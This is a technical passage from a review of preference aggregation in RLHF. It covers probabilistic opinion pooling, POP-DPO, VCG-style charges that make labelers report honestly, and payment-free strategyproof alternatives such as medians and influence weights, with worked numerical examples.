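Probabilistic opinions therefore don't reveal the unknown constant in each person's rewards, so pooling sets it by convention. In the Plackett-Luce model, $\log S_i$ measures (up to a constant) how satisfied a labeler expects to be with their own pick from the list, and pooling treats this satisfaction as equal for everyone. A person who loves both responses and a person who hates both can each report (0.6, 0.4), and pooling treats their reports identically. At α = −∞, the "worst-off" labeler for a response is just the one who gave it the lowest probability.

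Park and colleagues point out that pooling does not depend on the Plackett-Luce model and may suit other cases. But without that model's link to rewards, the welfare argument for choosing one α over another no longer applies.

### Training on pooled opinions

To train a model on pooled opinions, Park and colleagues adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the reward function and trains the policy directly on pairs of winning and losing responses. It raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, compared with the original model, and a parameter β controls how far the policy moves. Their version, POP-DPO (the first three letters stand for "probabilistic opinion pooling"), handles two responses per prompt and repeats three steps:

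1. Pool the labelers' opinions on each prompt at the chosen α.
2. Draw a winner $w$ at random, using the pooled probabilities. The other response is the loser $l$.
3. Adjust the policy π to increase the usual DPO objective, where σ is the logistic function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$:

$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(l)}\right)$$

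At α = 1 this amounts to ordinary DPO, because drawing a winner from the average opinion gives the same odds as picking a labeler at random and asking for a choice, provided that labelers choose with the probabilities they report. The method makes a difference only at other values of α. A developer could also replace the random draw by counting both orderings, weighted by the pooled probabilities, which gives the same objective on average with less noise.

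The trained model also need not reproduce the pooled opinion. If $q$ is the pooled opinion and the policy fits the data perfectly, the odds between the two responses become

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}\left(\frac{q(A)}{q(B)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1 and a pooled opinion of (1/3, 2/3), a model that started with equal odds would end up favoring B by 1,024 to 1. A small β therefore turns a mild collective preference into near certainty under any pooling rule. Park and colleagues prove no error bound for POP-DPO and report no experiments with it.

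### How one labeler can move the result

The pooling rule treats reports as labelers' true beliefs. Park and colleagues show with an example that one labeler can exploit this by misreporting, however many others there are. That labeler believes (0.6, 0.4) and all the others believe (0.2, 0.8). If everyone is honest, the rule at α = −∞ takes the lowest probabilities, 0.2 and 0.4, and returns (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeler reports (13/15, 2/15) instead, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 2/15, and the pooled opinion is (0.6, 0.4), which matches that labeler's true belief.

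The other labelers can retaliate. If one of them reports (1/30, 29/30), the result moves to (0.2, 0.8). The first labeler can then report an even smaller probability for the second response, and this can continue with reports ever closer to zero, where the rule breaks down.

The danger depends heavily on α. With 100 labelers and α = 1, even a report of (1, 0) moves the first response's pooled probability only from 0.204 to 0.208. At α = 0 or below, the same report is a veto and raises it to 1. A minimum of 1% prevents that, so suppose the labeler exaggerates as far as the minimum allows and reports (0.99, 0.01):

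| α | Everyone honest | One labeler exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| +∞ | 0.429 | 0.553 |
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.208 |
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.210 |
| −1 | 0.203 | 0.311 |
| −∞ | 0.333 | 0.952 |

Averaging limits how much one labeler can change the result, but doesn't make honesty the best strategy. Suppose half the labelers assign the two responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and half assign (0.2, 0.8). The honest average for the first response is 0.4. Each labeler in the first group gains by reporting a higher number for that response, and each in the second group gains by reporting a lower one. If the first group all report 1 and the second group all report 0, the average becomes 0.5, and the reports contain no more information than the single choices they were supposed to improve on.

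The axioms for combining rewards favor a finite negative α. When pooling probabilities, such values can let one person's exaggeration have a large effect even in a big group, because protecting whoever gives a response the lowest probability means trusting that person's number. A developer who wants that protection therefore most needs a charge that removes the gain from lying.

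## Charging labelers so that honest reports pay

Park and colleagues make each labeler pay for the effect of their report on everyone else. In their model, labeler $i$ has a true opinion $p_i$ and reports an opinion $P_i$, which may be different. If $A$ is the pooled opinion, the labeler's loss is

$$d(p_i, A) + c_i,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two opinions and $c_i$ is a charge. The developer wants a truthful mechanism, meaning a procedure in which honest reporting is a best strategy for each labeler whatever the others report.

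### Paying for the harm to others

The charge comes from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Participants state how much money each outcome is worth to them. The organizer picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant for the loss they cause the others.

Suppose response X is worth $5 to Ann, while response Y is worth $3 to Bob and $1 to Carol. X wins by $5 to $4. Without Ann, Y would have won and the other two would have been $4 better off, so Ann pays $4. Bob and Carol pay nothing, because removing either of them wouldn't change the result. Ann can't lower the price of X by understating its value to her, since the price depends only on what Bob and Carol report. If she reported less than $4, Y would win, and she would lose a response worth $1 more to her than its price.

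Park and colleagues ask labelers for opinions instead of sums of money. They treat a report $P_i$ as a statement that the outcome $A$ would cost the labeler $d(P_i,A)$. The developer then chooses the opinion with the smallest total distance to all the reports, and charges each labeler for the extra distance they impose on the others:

$$A=\arg\min_{q}\sum_{i} d(P_i,q),\qquad c_i=\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,A)-\min_{q}\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,q).$$

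This is the paper's equation 5.1, with a misprint corrected (the paper has $P_i$ where the charge needs $P_j$). Theorem 5.1 in the paper states that the mechanism is truthful and maximizes welfare. The proof is short. Labeler $i$'s loss, including the charge, is

$$d(p_i,A)+\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,A)-\min_{q}\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,q).$$

Labeler $i$'s report can't change the last term. The other two add up to the total distance from $A$ to labeler $i$'s true opinion and everyone else's reports. If labeler $i$ is honest, the developer picks the $A$ that minimizes this total. A lie leads to an $A$ with a total at least as large, so it never helps labeler $i$, even if the others are lying.

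To see the charge at work, take α = 1, where the pooled opinion is the average, and let $d$ be the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and large when $q$ gives little probability to something $p$ considers likely. Suppose two labelers hold the opinion (0.2, 0.8) and a third holds (0.6, 0.4). If the first two are honest, the third faces this choice (figures rounded):

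| Third labeler's report | Pooled opinion | Distance | Charge | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), honest | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.148 | 0.087 | 0.236 |
| (1, 0) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.036 | 0.310 | 0.346 |

Without the charge, the third labeler's best report would be (1, 0). With it, the labeler would lose more than they gained by lying. The other two labelers also pay, about 0.019 each when everyone is honest, because each of them pulls the average away from where the others would have put it. The three charges total 0.126.

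VCG can be too slow to compute when there are many possible outcomes. It is easy here because the developer pools the reports once with every labeler included and once more for each labeler, leaving that labeler out.

### One distance for each pooling rule

Theorem 5.2 connects the mechanism to the pooling rules. For each α other than 0 and 1, Park and colleagues use a variant of the Rényi divergence,

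$$d_\alpha(p,q)=\frac{\operatorname{sgn}(\alpha)}{1-\alpha}\Big(1-\sum_a p(a)^{\alpha}q(a)^{1-\alpha}\Big),$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}(\alpha)$ is 1 for positive α and −1 for negative α. At the opinion $q$ that minimizes the total distance, $\sum_i (P_i(a)/q(a))^{\alpha}$ has the same value for every response $a$. Solving for $q(a)$ gives something proportional to $(\sum_i P_i(a)^{\alpha})^{1/\alpha}$, which is the pooling rule. As α approaches 1, the distance becomes the KL divergence used above.

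The theorem also uses the KL divergence for α = 0, but it holds only after the order of the arguments is corrected. To get the geometric mean, the developer has to minimize the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P_i)$. Minimizing the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,q)$ gives the average, which is the rule for α = 1.

The case α = −∞ can't be repaired this way, which is awkward because Park and colleagues use it for their example of a labeler who gains by misreporting. In that example, the pooled opinion is the same whether one person or a million people hold the opposing opinion of (0.2, 0.8). A rule that minimizes total distance can't behave like this, because as more people hold that opinion, their distances dominate the sum and the result has to approach (0.2, 0.8). So although equation 5.1 covers large negative values of α, it cannot produce the α = −∞ rule from any distance that is smallest only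 when the two opinions agree.

The theorem also gives a developer no reason to prefer one α to another, because every finite α maximizes welfare by its own measure of distance, including the positive values that favor the better-off. A developer who picks α for reasons of fairness is also picking an assumption about what labelers care about, and the proof of truthfulness applies only if that assumption is correct.

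### How much labelers care

Even with the right formula for distance, the developer has to turn it into money. Suppose the charge is $10 per unit. That is correct for a labeler who would pay $10 to bring the pooled opinion one unit closer to their own, but people differ. In the example with three labelers, the third labeler's best report depends on how much they really care, compared with what the charge assumes:

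| How much they care | Best report |
|---|---|
| Not at all | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Half as much as assumed | (0.44, 0.56) |
| As much as assumed | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Twice as much | (0.8, 0.2) |

A labeler who cares more about the outcome than the developer assumed will exaggerate. One who cares less will move toward the others' reports to save money, and one who doesn't care at all will copy them, which brings the charge to zero. Ordinary VCG avoids this problem by asking people how much money each outcome is worth to them. Park and colleagues' version asks only for an opinion, which is simpler for labelers but doesn't show how much they care.

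The first row of the table matters most in practice. Companies often hire labelers who will never use the model in the language or on the subject they are judging. If these labelers want only to keep their pay, the mechanism rewards them for guessing and reporting the majority view. Minority opinions would then disappear from the data, which aggregation was supposed to prevent.

### Taxes and pay cuts

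Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF systems don't charge labelers, but consider charges reasonable when everyone has to share a single model. They suggest that a government agency regulating large models could impose them through taxes, or that a company such as OpenAI could build them into labelers' pay.

Under the paper's assumptions, an honest labeler who has to live with the trained model never does worse by taking part, even after paying the charge. If the third labeler stays away, for example, the pooled opinion is (0.2, 0.8) and their loss is 0.382, compared with 0.236 if they take part and pay. A hired labeler who doesn't use the model needs a fee that covers the charge. With α = 1, the charge for one prompt is always less than 1 unit, however many labelers there are, so a flat fee of 1 unit per prompt is enough. The fee doesn't affect anyone's incentives as long as it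 doesn't depend on what they report.

Collusion is harder to deal with, because the proof covers only one labeler acting alone. If the two labelers who hold (0.2, 0.8) agree to report (0.1, 0.9), each one's total loss falls from 0.063 to 0.046, while the third labeler's rises from 0.236 to 0.417. Each colluder's more extreme report makes the other's influence look less harmful.

The model also assumes that labelers care about the pooled opinion, whereas most people would care about how the trained model behaves. If POP-DPO starts from equal odds with β = 0.1, three honest reports give the first response a probability of about 0.1%. If the third labeler instead reports (1, 0), that probability rises to 21%. The third labeler's distance from the trained model then falls from 3.49 to 0.36 for an extra charge of only 0.22, so the labeler gains by lying.

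Park and colleagues did not test the mechanism on people, so there is no evidence on whether labelers would understand the charge or respond to it.

### Truthfulness without payments

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) reject payments as often impractical and ask what a developer can achieve without them. They assume that each response has known features and that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of those features.

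Zhang and coauthors first show that labelers can manipulate two existing methods, MaxMin-RLHF and the version of Zhong and colleagues' method that maximizes average reward. Suppose response a has features (0.5, 0.5) and response b has (0.75, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second. Response a wins because its total reward is 1, against 0.75 for b, and labeler 1 gets 0.5. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's reported total drops to 0.5, so b wins and labeler 1 gets 0.75.

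The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF when labeler 2 gives both features a weight of one half. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' version of this example, the policy switches entirely to b. If the policy can mix responses, as MaxMin-RLHF allows, it gives b 57% of the time, which still raises labeler 1's reward from 0.5 to 0.64.

In the worst case, one liar can destroy nearly all the welfare that the average-reward method would otherwise produce. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which the liar claims to love a feature that nobody cares about, and the policy switches to a response that is almost worthless to everyone. The liar's claimed preference has as much weight in this case as everyone else's real preferences combined, so the result shows that such a loss is possible but gives little indication of how often it would happen.

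Their main negative result is that, without payments or further assumptions, no truthful method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare with $k$ labelers. It rests on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which shows that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes, doesn't use chance, and no voter can gain by lying, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's favorite always wins.

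Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, and each favorite only about 1. A dictatorship picks the dictator's favorite, so it gets about a tenth of the best total. Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help, because the winner is still somebody's favorite. The remaining truthful rules only choose between two fixed responses, and the shared second choice may not be one of them.

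This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.1, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order and care only about the outcome. With charges, the second assumption no longer holds. Park and colleagues also drop the first, since in their model every labeler prefers pooled opinions closer to their own.

Dropping the first assumption alone can be enough. With only two responses, an opinion is a single number, and a labeler's loss grows as the pooled number moves away from theirs in either direction. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that in such cases no one gains by misreporting if the pooled number is the median. In the example with three labelers, the median of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.2, and the third labeler can't move it by exaggerating.

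The median needs no money and no particular formula for distance, and it resists collusion, but it doesn't account for how far away the minority is. The labelers' total distance is 0.382 under the median and 0.236 under the average, but charges of 0.126 bring the second figure to 0.362. Unless the money goes to something useful, the charges cancel most of the gain from using the average. POP-DPO handles only two responses per prompt, so a developer using it could choose the median instead. With three or more responses, the medians may not add up to 1, and rescaling them can make lying worthwhile again.

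### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to reward functions. Their method estimates each labeler's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows for estimation error by choosing the policy that does best in the worst plausible case. It needs the extra assumption that a policy can raise or lower the average level of each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the weight is negative. In effect, labelers hold a separate majority vote on each feature, so overstating a weight achieves nothing. This assumption is strong for text, where features such as length and detail tend to rise and fall together.

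If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would be a best strategy. With $n$ comparisons per labeler and $m$ features, errors in estimating the weights mean that a labeler could still gain an amount of order $\kappa\sqrt{m/n}$ by lying, where $\kappa$ is large if the labeler's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the best average welfare as labelers and comparisons increase. This claim relies on a lemma that the median weight approaches the average weight as more labelers join, which is true if people's weights are spread evenly around the average but not in general. In the Pell Grant example, the average effect of mentioning the grant is a gain of 1.2, but the median is a loss of 1, however many labelers there are, so the method would leave the grant out, as ordinary RLHF does. Kleine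 Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs but no experiments.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies ordinary RLHF when labelers can't fake the strength of a preference. If labelers always pick the same side of a given comparison, they can lie only about which side they prefer. The paper finds that RLHF then converges to a truthful rule called voting by issues, which settles separate questions one at a time. This result must depend on what labelers want, because A's supporters in the Borda election described earlier gained by reversing a single comparison.

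### Charging for the trained model

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) keep payments but base them on the trained model. Groups, such as the departments of a company or hospitals in one city, share the cost of one model. Each group reports its size and a reward function, and values the model by the average reward of the model's responses. The developer maximizes the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating the value of the response it likes least.

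Their payment rule is a version of VCG that includes the penalty. It makes honesty a best strategy and never leaves an honest group worse off than paying nothing and getting nothing. For the common penalties they study, any other truthful payment rule differs from it only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If errors in a reward function are at most $\varepsilon$, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting it.

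This setting suits charges better than Park and colleagues' does, since the participants are customers who expect to pay and who care about the model they get. Charging them still requires a common exchange rate between reward and money. It also takes a lot of computation, because calculating each group's payment means training another model without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing intermediate versions of the main model requires no extra training but gives up the strict guarantee of truthfulness. Stopping the extra training runs early keeps the guarantee, but some payments may become negative. Their payment rule doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF or Nash welfare, whose objectives aren't sums over groups.

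Zhang and coauthors tested the payment on Llama-2 7B, an open language model, using reward functions to represent two groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless responses and the other wanted humorous ones. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its differences from the other group got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than the gain. Honesty was best in every case they report, although they tried only these two kinds of lie.

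### Paying with influence

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) reward workers with influence over later rounds instead of money. The paper extends their *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024). A platform such as a navigation app asks workers which of two answers about traffic is right and takes a weighted average of their reported probabilities. Once road sensors reveal the truth, the platform adjusts each worker's weight according to their accuracy. Workers who want to keep their influence do best by reporting honestly.

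Hao and Duan prove that over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall compared with relying on the most accurate worker grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. Under the median rule, the total can grow in proportion to $T$ because the median never gives the best worker full credit. They also consider it costly to settle a payment with a mobile user for every question. But their scheme needs a right answer the platform can check later, and no sensor can reveal whether a labeler was right to prefer a shorter response.

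Economists have also designed payments for subjective answers that nobody can check. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points to peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which pay people based on how their answers compare with other people's. Rawat also notes that labelers may be inattentive or ideologically motivated as well as strategic. Inattention is a problem for Park and colleagues' mechanism too, which assumes that labelers already know their own opinions and doesn't separately reward the work of forming them.
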